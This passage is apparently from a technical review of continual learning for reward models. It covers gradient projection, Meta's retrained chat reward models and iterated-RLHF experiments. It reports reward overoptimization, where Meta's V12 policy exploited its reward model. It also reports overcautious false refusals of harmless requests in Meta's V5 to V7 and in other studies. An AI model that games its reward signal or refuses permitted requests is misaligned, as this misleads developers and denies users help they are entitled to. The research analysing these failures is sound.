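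These comparisons vary the choice of pairs, so they can't show whether the update prevents forgetting. One other test keeps the choice of pairs fixed and trains every parameter of a one-billion-parameter reward model with either the one-pass update or the standard one. The two perform comparably, which is encouraging because the features change in this setting and the theory no longer holds, a case Li and colleagues leave to future work. But the test again measures the reward that the policy earns as it moves through the chunks.

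The results don't include the reward model's accuracy on pairs from earlier chunks, so readers can't calculate backward transfer. Cumulative reward could reveal severe forgetting if later prompts depended on what the model had lost. It would barely change if the model reversed its ranking on a rare safety question, particularly as nothing in the description suggests that the chunks differ in subject.

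The missing measurement would take little extra work. The last layer's full matrix fits in 67 megabytes, so researchers could run the same sequence with the full matrix, with only its diagonal, with scalar damping and with no protection, then score each version on held-out pairs from every earlier chunk. Ordering the chunks by subject, with the safety pairs first, would make the test much harder.

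## An image reward model extended by removing conflicting gradients

HPSv3++ is a reward model that scores images generated from text prompts. Its developers wanted it to judge images from newer generators without losing what its predecessor, HPSv3, had learned about older ones. At each training step, they compared the gradients of old and new preference pairs and removed any part of the new gradient that conflicted with the old one, which required no stored curvature. They also measured accuracy on the old data afterwards, which the one-pass experiments left out.

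### Old and new comparisons of images

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) introduced the original model and HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons between images that share a prompt. The images come from 16 generators and from real photographs. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except for images from Midjourney, where users' own choices served as labels.

*HPSv3++* (2026) adds a second dataset, HPDv3++, with about 212,000 pairs. All its images come from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator that HPDv3 doesn't include. Annotators saw six images for each prompt and picked the best and the worst, once for aesthetic quality and once for how closely the image followed the prompt.

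The developers then dropped every pair on which both HPSv3 and a separate vision-language model disagreed with the annotators. This removes labelling errors, but probably also some pairs on which people's preferences really contradict the old reward model. The filtered data therefore conflict less with HPSv3 than the raw labels did, which makes forgetting less likely from the start.

The developers first moved HPSv3 to a newer base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then trained all its parameters in one pass over 191,466 new pairs with the usual loss $-\log\sigma(m)$. The paper calls this Stage 1, the only stage for which it describes a projection.

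### Removing the conflict from a gradient

Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the loss gradient on a batch of new pairs and $g_{\text{ref}}$, the reference gradient, the one on a batch of old pairs. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the old loss by approximately

$$-\eta\; g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

If the inner product is positive, the step lowers both losses. If it is negative, the step raises the old loss, and the method subtracts the part of the new gradient that lies along the reference gradient:

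$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

Take $g_{\text{new}} = (3, 1)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (-1, 1)$. Their inner product is −2, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ would lower the new loss by about 1.0 and raise the old loss by about 0.2. The squared length of $g_{\text{ref}}$ is 2, which gives

$$g_{\text{proj}} = (3, 1) - \frac{-2}{2}\,(-1, 1) = (2, 2).$$

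This vector is perpendicular to $g_{\text{ref}}$, so the estimated change in the old loss is zero. The step still lowers the new loss by about 0.8.

The estimate is first-order, so it ignores curvature. If the old loss has a curvature of 10 along the direction $(1, 1)$ and none perpendicular to it, the projected step raises the old loss by 0.4. The original step would have raised it by 0.6, so the projection prevents only a third of the increase.

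At each training step, HPSv3++ draws one batch of new pairs and one reference batch from 285,000 stored HPDv3 pairs, then computes the gradient on each batch at the current parameters. It applies the projection only when the inner product of the two gradients is zero or negative. The reference batch holds two pairs per GPU, or 16 across the eight GPUs.

The paper calls this orthogonal gradient descent, but HPSv3++ follows the rule that *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) proposed. That rule computes a reference gradient from stored examples and projects the new gradient only when the two conflict. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) gave the name to a different method, which stores gradients of the network's outputs at the end of each task, needs no old data after that, and projects every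 later gradient whether or not it conflicts.

Farajtabar and colleagues compared stored output gradients with Chaudhry's rule on five tasks, each using handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently. After training on the last task, accuracy on the first was 79.5% with stored output gradients, 85.5% with Chaudhry's rule and 60.6% with no protection against forgetting. The two methods' average accuracies across all five tasks were only a percentage point apart.

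For rare preferences, the difference between the rules matters more. Chaudhry's rule is meant to keep the average old loss from rising, so a gain on one old preference can hide a loss on another. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's earlier method, which has a separate constraint for each task, gives better worst-case protection. If one old pair in 1,000 concerns a particular safety judgment, a batch of 16 will include one in only 1.6% of steps. Even then, a confidently ranked pair has such a small loss gradient that it barely affects the reference direction. The reward-model version of Farajtabar's method would avoid this problem by storing the gradient of the pair's margin instead.

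### Accuracy before and after

The table gives the share of test pairs that each version ranked correctly.

| Version | Old data (HPDv3) | New data: aesthetics | New data: following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 on the newer base model | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After Stage 1, with projection | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After Stage 2 | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

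Stage 1 starts from the model in the second row. It raised accuracy on the new data by 7.5 and 12.4 points and lowered accuracy on the old data by 1.1 points. That loss is uncertain, because elsewhere *HPSv3++* reports the Stage 1 model's accuracy on HPDv3 as 77.3% to 77.5%. The reward model clearly learned the new preferences without a large average loss on the old ones.

The results can't establish the paper's claim that the projection is effective at preventing forgetting, because the developers report no Stage 1 run without it. Ordinary training might have caused just as little forgetting, since the learning rate was very low ($5 \times 10^{-7}$), the single pass took only about 3,000 updates, and the filter had already removed some of the conflicting labels.

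The paper also doesn't compare the projection with replay, although the developers had the old pairs. It calls the projection's extra computation negligible, but every reference batch needs its own forward and backward pass. Given the batch sizes, this adds 25% to 100% to the computation, depending on whether the code draws a reference batch once per update or once per partial batch. Replay on the same old batches would take about as much extra computation. A useful test would run Stage 1 three times from the same starting point, once with no protection, once with the projection and once with the old batches added to the loss.

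The jump to 86.7% on the old data came in Stage 2, which froze most of the network and trained the remaining parts on labelled pairs and unlabelled images from several generators. One of the components estimates how capable an image's generator is. Accuracy on HPDv3 was 86.7% when the developers trained this component from random values, but only 77.8% when they pretrained and froze it. These ablations all start from the same Stage 1 model, so they don't test the projection's effect. It is also unclear how much Stage 2 relied on old labels, because the text and tables list only new aesthetic pairs as labelled data, while a figure caption names HPDv3.

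### Safety training with and without a projection

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, ran the missing kind of comparison, but on policies instead of reward models. They trained chat models to be safer while trying to preserve their general abilities. Their method computes one reference gradient for helpfulness and another for truthfulness, from 200 examples each, and removes both directions from every safety gradient. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with direct preference optimization. Higher is better in every column.

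| Training | Factual questions | Following instructions | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3.33 | 64.33 | 44.83 |
| No protection | 1.57 | 63.22 | 63.60 |
| Replay of 10,000 general examples | 3.29 | 62.85 | 46.89 |
| Projection, refreshed every 5 steps | 3.35 | 63.40 | 72.64 |
| Projection, one averaged direction | 3.28 | 61.00 | 72.87 |
| Projection, never refreshed | 1.50 | 60.81 | 65.07 |

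With fresh reference gradients, the projection preserved factual accuracy without weakening the safety training. Replay also preserved factual accuracy but almost cancelled the safety gain, perhaps because general examples made up half the mixture. When Sun and colleagues never refreshed the reference gradients, factual accuracy dropped as far as it did with no protection. Keeping old gradients instead of old data is therefore risky, because gradients can go out of date, as curvature does. Averaging the two directions into one gave worse instruction following. HPSv3++ averages all its old preferences in a similar way.

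### Adam can undo the projection

A projected gradient is perpendicular to the reference gradient, but the optimizer's step may not be. If Adam divides the two parameters' gradients by 1 and 4 in the earlier example, the projected gradient $(2, 2)$ becomes a step along $(2, 0.5)$. Its inner product with the reference gradient $(-1, 1)$ is −1.5, so the old loss rises again, though less than it would have without the projection.

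*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that agents trained with Adam on three games in sequence forgot the old games under two projection methods, much as they did under ordinary training. The remedy is to project the update Adam produces instead of the gradient it receives. HPSv3++ uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, and describes projecting the gradient before the update, so it may have the same problem.

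Momentum can also introduce conflicts, because Adam combines the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones. Earlier gradients that were perpendicular to their own reference gradients may conflict with the current reference gradient. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, studied this in small language models that learned to classify sentiment and then news topics. In all 13 runs they analysed step by step, the stored gradients pushed probability away from the old answers overall while the current gradients pushed it back, so correcting only the current gradient would have missed the main cause of the shift.

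The same experiments give some support to first-order rules, because the first-order estimate for the whole step already showed most of the large increases in old loss that Ruscio and colleagues sampled. But small errors can add up. In one run, the first-order terms predicted that the loss from probability leaving the old answers would fall by a total of 0.46, but it rose by 0.14. An inner product near zero therefore doesn't guarantee that an old preference will survive.

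### A projection compared with a curvature penalty

Replay, projection and a quadratic penalty each add a correction to the new gradient, but the corrections differ in source and size.

| Method | Correction added to $g_{\text{new}}$ | What the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | $w\, g_{\text{ref}}$, with a fixed weight $w$ | Old pairs |
| Projection on conflict | $c\, g_{\text{ref}}$, with $c$ just large enough to cancel the conflict | Old pairs |
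| Curvature penalty | $\Sigma\,(\theta - \theta^*)$ | Anchor and curvature |

Near the old solution, a penalty with accurate curvature gives nearly the same gradient as the old data. The projection computes the old-data gradient directly at the current parameters, so it accounts for all interactions between them without storing a curvature matrix. However, it needs the old preference pairs throughout the round.

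In the earlier single-parameter example, the best value of $w$ for the old pairs is zero. As soon as $w$ rises above zero, the old and new gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so the projection removes the entire new gradient. Training stops there whether the old valley is steep or flat, although a correct penalty would let $w$ move much further in the flat valley. With billions of parameters, the gradients will rarely be exactly opposed, so a projection usually blocks much less.

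At the start of a round, the projection has little useful signal. If the model fits the old data well, the average gradient on that data is close to zero, and the gradient of 16 random pairs is mostly noise. The penalty also has no effect on the first step, but its stored curvature gives the right correction as soon as the parameters move.

### Orthogonality measured with the Fisher information

Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, combine stored gradients with curvature. Let the columns of $G$ be output gradients from earlier tasks. Ordinary orthogonality requires a step $v$ to satisfy $G^{\top} v = 0$. The Fisher-orthogonal condition is

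$$G^{\top} F_{\text{old}}\, v = 0,$$

where $F_{\text{old}}$ is the Fisher information of the old data. The method also limits how much a step may change the model's predictions on the new data, measured with $F_{\text{new}}$. The step that lowers the new loss fastest under both conditions is proportional to

$$-F_{\text{new}}^{-1}\Big(g - F_{\text{old}}\, G\,\big(G^{\top} F_{\text{old}} F_{\text{new}}^{-1} F_{\text{old}}\, G\big)^{-1} G^{\top} F_{\text{old}} F_{\text{new}}^{-1}\, g\Big).$$

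The large bracket removes the part of the gradient that would violate the Fisher-orthogonal condition. The formula printed in the paper lacks the last $F_{\text{new}}^{-1}$, so its steps don't in general meet that condition exactly.

The two kinds of geometry are hard to combine. *ONG* (Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati, 2025) multiplied both the new and the stored gradients by an inverse Fisher matrix and then used an ordinary projection. On 15 shuffles of the digits, average forgetting was 58.7 points, compared with 4.2 for Farajtabar's method. This is probably because a step perpendicular to a rescaled gradient is generally not perpendicular to the original one, so the old outputs change.

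Garg and colleagues report that their new method was more accurate than ordinary orthogonal gradient descent on four of five image benchmarks, all but shuffled digits. Elastic weight consolidation did about as well as the new method on rotated digits. The new method took 40–80% more time than either, and all the networks were small image classifiers.

The full Fisher matrix is too large even for these networks, so the method falls back on the diagonal approximation. The earlier two-parameter reward model shows how this can go wrong. Its safety pairs have the margin $2a + b$, and a developer would store the margin's gradient, $(2, 1)$. With the full matrix, the Fisher-orthogonal condition reduces to $2\Delta a + \Delta b = 0$, which keeps the margin at 2. Ordinary orthogonality gives the same result. With the diagonal values of 42 and 10.5, the condition becomes

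$$84\,\Delta a + 10.5\,\Delta b = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta b = -8\,\Delta a.$$

If $a$ rises by 0.5, $b$ must now fall by 4, and the safety margin drops from 2 to −1. In this example, measuring orthogonality with a diagonal Fisher matrix is worse than not using the Fisher information.

Storing gradients is another obstacle for large reward models. Garg and colleagues keep 80 gradients per task. The released weights of HPSv3++ take 17.6 gigabytes (HPSv3++ Team, 2026), so 80 gradients at the same precision would take about 1.4 terabytes per round. If training changes only a last layer of 4,096 weights, the 80 gradients take about a megabyte.

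## Meta's chat reward models, retrained on every batch

Meta measured forgetting across four successive versions of a reward model, a longer series than the single extension measured in HPSv3++. Each version ranked pairs from the same four batches. The reward models belong to CharacterFlywheel, which Meta described in March 2026 and uses to improve the language models behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

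Starting from Llama 3.1, Meta made 15 versions of the policy between March 2024 and March 2025, and opened the product to the public in July 2024. In each round, annotators compare answers from chats with internal testers and users, and Meta trains reward models on the comparisons. Meta then trains the policy on answers that the reward models scored highly, trains it on a small set of preference pairs for urgent fixes, and finishes with reinforcement learning against the reward models. Since the launch, Meta has run a week-long A/B test of every new version, giving the new model to one random group of users and the current model to another.

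Each reward model is a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on all the batches collected so far. Meta has used all its preference data for reward modelling for several years. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same policy, after removing pairs whose answers are too similar. CharacterFlywheel therefore shows how retraining on all the data, the simplest defence against forgetting, performs in a commercial product.

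### Four versions on four batches

The batches date from September to December 2024. Each version was trained on the batch from its own date and all earlier data, so the entries to the right of the diagonal are for data it was not trained on. In static chats, annotators judge answers to a fixed conversation.

| Static chats: version | 23 Sept batch | 18 Oct batch | 18 Nov batch | 29 Dec batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
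| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

In interactive chats, annotators hold the conversation themselves and choose between two answers at every turn.

| Interactive chats: version | 23 Sept batch | 18 Oct batch | 18 Nov batch | 29 Dec batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
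| 23 September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Meta doesn't calculate backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier batches after later training, but the tables contain everything needed. In percentage points, it is

$$\text{static: } \frac{1.7 + 1.4 + 2.9}{3} = +2.0, \qquad \text{interactive: } \frac{3.6 - 1.3 + 2.0}{3} \approx +1.4.$$

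Both values are positive, so on average the reward model became slightly better at judging old pairs. Meta considers these gains too small to be significant and concludes that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences.

Only one batch ended below its starting point. Accuracy on the interactive chats from October started at 64.4%, fell to 62.4% in November and recovered only to 63.1% in December. The overall loss of 1.3 points could easily be chance in a test set of 1,000 pairs, but probably not in one of 10,000. Meta doesn't report test-set sizes, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

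Backward transfer also leaves out drops in accuracy that later rounds reverse. On the static chats from September, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 71.5% in October before it rose again. The drop is small, but a similar one on an important subject could do harm even if it lasted only one round, because the developer may train and release a policy with the weaker reward model.

### Why the batches did not conflict

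The batches clearly differ. Before training on the next batch, each version of the reward model correctly ranked only 56% to 62% of the static pairs in it and 50% to 55% of the interactive ones. Guessing would give 50%. Training on that batch then raised accuracy on it by 12 to 17 points. Differences this large between old and new data could well have pulled the reward model in opposite directions.

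Meta attributes the lack of conflict to its annotation guidelines, which it kept consistent and changed only when the product required it. Consistent guidelines prevent new labels from contradicting old ones, so a single model can fit both. Meta did adjust the guidelines after the twelfth version of the policy because that version used too many emojis.

Consistent labels alone don't prevent forgetting, though. The good retention probably came more directly from keeping the old pairs in the training data. Meta didn't train a comparison version without those pairs, so we can't tell from the tables how much they contributed.

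The poor results on unseen batches suggest that the contribution was large. If a model trained on the September data does so poorly on the October pairs, one trained only on the October data would probably do poorly on the September pairs. If a developer instead continued training the September version, the model would start with its earlier knowledge intact, but it is unclear how much of that knowledge would survive.

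Meta also cites accuracy on all the data combined, which rose from 65.2% to 74.6% on static chats. This is weak evidence of retention, because the September version had never trained on the three later batches. Between the first and last versions, accuracy rose by 16 to 20 points on those batches but only 1.7 points on the September batch, so most of the combined improvement must have come from learning the new data.

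### What an average over a batch can hide

Neither table has a separate safety column, so the averages could hide reversed rankings on the few pairs where one answer is dangerous.

In an earlier project, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tested both on each kind of data. *Llama 2* reports that the safety model was 64.5% accurate on the safety test set and the helpfulness model 62.8%, a gap of only 1.7 points. But on the pairs where annotators considered one answer significantly better, the helpfulness model was wrong 10.1% of the time and the safety model 5.7%, so the helpfulness model made almost 80% more mistakes.

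The column may be missing partly because the CharacterFlywheel reward models mainly estimate how engaging an answer is. Meta handles safety largely through other means, including safety examples in the policy's training data, automatic filters and a review by testers who try to provoke bad answers. The reward models' safety rankings still matter, because reinforcement learning comes after the safety fixes to the policy, and a reward model that scores an engaging but unsafe answer too highly could weaken those fixes.

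A table organized by date also can't show differences between languages. Meta found from user traffic that its policy answered Hindi speakers in English and that a reward model was biased toward those English answers. It collected extra preference pairs to correct the bias and added Hindi examples to the policy's training. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

Noisy labels can also make a real loss look smaller. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels is wrong at random, a true drop in accuracy of $\Delta$ appears as

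$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\Delta,$$

so with 30% of labels wrong, a five-point loss looks like a two-point loss.

In one Meta experiment, three annotators judged each pair in a sample of user chats. The team tested reward models both on one randomly chosen label per pair and on only the pairs where all three agreed. With single labels, the untrained baseline reached 59.0% and the trained models 58.9% to 60.2%. On the unanimous pairs, the baseline reached 66.8% and the trained models 70.6% to 71.0%. Testing on single labels hid nearly all of the improvement, and it could hide forgetting just as well. It is worth paying several annotators to label the test pairs for old preferences that a developer particularly wants to keep.

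### A high predicted win rate and less engagement

The worst setback after the launch came with V12, a version of the policy that Meta released on 25 November 2024. Before releasing a version, Meta estimates its win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new policy's answer higher than the old one's. The reward model trained on user chats gave V12 a win rate of 70.7%, the highest of any version.

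In the A/B test, however, engagement breadth, roughly the share of users who chat on a given day, was practically unchanged. Engagement depth, the amount of activity among those who chat, fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval about −5.6% to −0.2%). A second reward model, trained on internal chats, had preferred V12's answers only 43.7% of the time.

| Policy version | Win rate, user-chat model | Win rate, internal-chat model | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
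|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

Meta concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy toward answers that the reward model could not score reliably. It capped the predicted win rate at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a large disagreement between the two reward models as a warning.

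In Meta's figures, disagreement between the two reward models looks like a better warning sign than a win rate above the 65% ceiling. Meta writes that V13 to V15 respected the limit, but V14 had a win rate of 68.1% with the user-chat model and the largest gain in breadth. V11 was also above 65%, and its depth rose by 18.2%. A strict ceiling would have blocked these two versions, which were among the most successful. The two reward models differed by 27 points on V12 and by no more than 11 on any other version. With only one failure to learn from, any exact threshold is a guess.

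### Why this was not forgetting

V12 failed because the policy overfitted to the reward model, which is the overoptimization described earlier. Unlike forgetting, which is a change in the reward model, overoptimization can happen while the reward model stays the same.

A table of old batches would not have revealed the problem. The last reward model in the table before V12's release dates from 18 November, and it correctly ranked 72% to 74% of the static pairs in each of the three batches up to that date. Those pairs contain answers from earlier policies, not the unusual answers that V12 had learned to give. The November version's accuracy on the December batch, the entry most likely to reflect V12's answers, was 61.9%. That was higher than either earlier version's accuracy on its next batch, so it would not have looked like a problem, and it became available only after annotators had labelled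 the new answers.

Other experiments confirm that good accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't guarantee a good policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a test set for reward models, used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the test set produced about equally good policies. But some high-scoring ones helped very little when they had been trained from a different base model than the policy. The paper concludes that accuracy is necessary for successful training but not sufficient.

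Limiting how far a policy may move does have a theoretical basis. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest achievable improvement in true reward is roughly

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(pM)\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. $K$ limits the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much its distribution of answers differs from that of the starting policy. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, further movement brings no gain and risks overoptimization. If $pM$ is 10,000, the useful limit is about 9.2. Ten times as much data raises it to only 11.5 and the achievable improvement by 12%. In experiments with a large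 reward model in the role of the human annotators, a curve of this shape fitted the results closely.

A cap on the win rate is a cruder limit, since it compares each policy only with its predecessor. After many versions, each with a modest win rate over the last, the policy's answers can be very different from those in the early batches. Fresh comparisons partly compensate for this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new feedback slows overoptimization, although the gains shrink each round.

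### Refusals of harmless requests

In an earlier regression, the policy declined more harmless requests, though Meta clearly wanted it to keep answering them. On internal chats, with a language model as the judge, the rate of these false refusals rose from 17.0% in V4 to 29.0% in V5, which Meta released in June 2024. It was still 23.6% in V6 and 22.0% in V7, the last version before Meta's post-launch series.

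Meta attributes such rises to overly cautious safety training and says its process corrects itself within a few versions. This recovery took longer than that suggests, with the rate returning to its V4 level only in V10, at the end of September, 15 weeks after V5.

These figures describe the policy and predate all four reward models in the tables. They can't show whether a reward model had lost its preference for answering harmless questions. It may never have learned that preference properly, or the policy's other training data may have caused the refusals.

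A reward model can favour needless refusals without having forgotten anything. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When harmlessness received most of the weight, the policies refused even to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, so its scores could not reveal the error. A second reward model, which the researchers had kept out of training, penalized the refusals and so exposed the error, as a second model had done with V12.

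Anthropic had a similar problem in 2022, when early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A policy could easily score well on harmlessness with a plain refusal, and the comparisons contained little about what a better answer to a harmful request would look like. Anthropic partly solved the problem by training the policy on more helpfulness prompts.

To find out which model is at fault, a developer could keep a fixed set of harmless questions, each with a good answer and a refusal, and score both responses with every version of the reward model. If the good answers scored higher than the refusals before an update and lower afterwards, the reward model has forgotten the preference. If they scored lower from the start, the reward model needs better data. If they still score higher, the policy's training is more likely to be the cause.

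## Keeping or discarding earlier data in controlled experiments

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares training on every batch with training on only the newest, a comparison missing from Meta's tables. It uses a simulation small enough to repeat with several random seeds.

### Four simulated rounds

The simulation uses AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for research on human feedback. A seven-billion-parameter reward model replaces the annotators, and its scores serve as the ground truth. The policy has 410 million parameters, and the reward models that train it have 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each round, the policy answers 1,000 instructions twice, the large model labels the pairs of answers, a new reward model trains on them, and the policy trains against it for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and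 varied three parts of the procedure.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs for the new reward model | Latest round only; all rounds; an equal sample from each round, with the total held constant |
| Score that the policy tries to raise | Latest reward model; mean or minimum over all reward models so far; one model with averaged parameters |
| Starting point of the policy | Original policy; last round's policy; a point between the last round's start and end |

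Keeping all the pairs gave the best policies, most clearly when the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original was between 50 and 200. After one round, the true score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive with every data-handling method, including training on only the latest pairs. Fresh comparisons were therefore enough to prevent the collapse, and keeping the older ones improved the policies further. The paper's introduction calls this improvement dramatic, but its results section says only that the alternatives "do not quite match" keeping everything.

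Much of the gain probably came from the amount of data. By round 4, the reward model that kept everything had 4,000 pairs, and the one that kept only the latest pairs had 1,000. The equal sample held the total constant and did only slightly better than the latest pairs alone. A set of 4,000 fresh pairs might have worked as well as 1,000 fresh and 3,000 old ones, but it would have required four times as much labelling.

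The experiment is also an easy test of forgetting. Every reward model started from the same checkpoint, so one that trained on only the latest pairs had never learned the earlier ones and so couldn't forget them. All rounds drew their instructions from the same pool, so new pairs covered the same subjects as old ones. Wolf and colleagues don't report accuracy on earlier rounds' pairs, so readers can't calculate backward transfer.

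In the final round, training on only the latest pairs did well on a measure that compares the distribution of each reward model's scores with that of the true scores. But the measure ignores which answer received which score. If one model gives three answers scores of 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 2 and 1, the distributions are identical even though the ranking is reversed.

Combining old reward models did not work as well as combining the data when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, taking the mean or minimum of all versions' scores worked nearly as well as keeping all the preference pairs by round 4. This could help a developer who has to delete old pairs but may keep old reward models. For example, if March's version gives a nerve gas recipe a score of −4 and April's gives it 3, the minimum is still −4. However, the versions must first share a common zero point,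 because a version whose scores all run five points lower would nearly always supply the minimum. Running every version during policy training also takes more computation each round.

### Policies that did not recover

Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round 2, and their average true score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. When Wolf and colleagues kept the same sampling of pairs but restarted from the original policy, the score improved every round. They attribute the difference to falling entropy, which leaves a policy's answers so similar after long training that it rarely produces a better one to learn from. Starting each round from a policy between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised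 most did not recover.

Repairing a reward model may therefore not fix a policy that was trained on its mistakes. A developer who restores a lost preference to the reward model should probably also go back to a policy from before the preference was lost, instead of continuing to train the current one.

### How the policy influences the next reward model

The policy writes the answers that annotators compare, so it affects what the next reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive the size of this effect. They treat each round as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting its parameters to labels on the policy's answers.

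Let $\psi$ be the policy's parameters and $\theta$ the reward model's. The policy's objective $J(\psi,\theta)$ is its average score minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The reward model's loss on the policy's answers is $L(\psi,\theta)$, with its minimum at $\theta^*(\psi)$. Because $\theta^*$ depends on $\psi$, the full gradient of the policy's objective has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{d\psi}\, J\big(\psi, \theta^*(\psi)\big) = \underbrace{\nabla_\psi J}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}} - \underbrace{(\nabla_\theta J)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla^2_{\theta\psi} L}_{\text{steering}}$$

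The steering term is easiest to read from right to left. A change in the policy alters the slope of the reward model's loss, the inverse of the Hessian $H$ converts that into a change in the parameters, and $\nabla_\theta J$ converts the parameter change into a change in scores. The reward model's parameters change most in directions where the loss on its current data is flat. Standard training uses only the first part and treats the reward model as fixed.

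The same result can be written as a correction to the score of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \bar g^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x,y)$$

Here $\ell$ is the reward model's loss on that answer, and $\bar g$ is the gradient of the average score with respect to $\theta$. The correction estimates how much the average score would change, per unit of added weight, if the answer were weighted slightly more in the reward model's training.

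Gauthier and colleagues use "alignment collapse" to describe what can go wrong when a policy ignores this correction. The reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true value plus an error. Policy training can't separate the two, so the policy drifts toward overrated answers. The next reward model may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved to other answers that haven't been labelled. The paper's abstract goes further, describing the feedback as reinforcing the errors. With accurate labels, that seems likely only if the reward model is too simple to fix one error without causing another. In a small simulation, collapse was indeed severe when the reward model had two layers of 32 units, and it largely disappeared with two layers of 256.

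### A correction and its test

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding the correction to the policy's objective, which they call foresighted policy optimization. The exact version needs $H^{-1}$, which takes too much computation for a large model. They replace $H$ with the identity matrix and consider only how training on an answer changes that answer's own score. For a reward model that learns true values $U$ by squared error, the correction becomes

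$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\, \lVert \nabla_\theta r(x,y) \rVert^2.$$

Suppose two answers have scores of 8 and 6 but true values of 5 and 7. With a squared gradient length of 2 and a weight of 0.5 on the correction, their corrected scores equal their true values, so the policy now favours the better answer. This match shows how much the formula relies on already knowing $U$. A second version avoids this by using the change in score between two successive reward models. If retraining lowers an answer's score, the earlier model probably overrated it.

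Replacing the curvature with the identity matrix is as crude as scalar damping, but in the simulation it changed the direction of the policy gradients only slightly. The gradients from the exact and simplified corrections had an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means the same direction. However, that policy had only ten parameters, so large differences in the reward model's parameters could still produce similar policy gradients. The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss curves upward in every direction, and the measured Hessian violated this assumption at all 81 checkpoints.

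The language-model test used a one-billion-parameter Llama policy and a reward model in which only the last layer changed. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight answers and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. Another language model compared the resulting policies' answers to 817 questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods.

| Correction, compared with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
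|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Uses successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

Foresight may not explain the first result, because that version uses the simulated annotator to choose answers and standard training doesn't. The annotator was a frozen copy of the Llama model that the policy started from, and it rated answers by the probability it assigned to their text. The correction may simply have kept the policy closer to its starting point. The second comparison is fairer, but its evidence is weak because nearly half the questions ended in ties, each policy came from a single training run, and the p-value of 0.029 is one-sided (about 0.06 two-sided).

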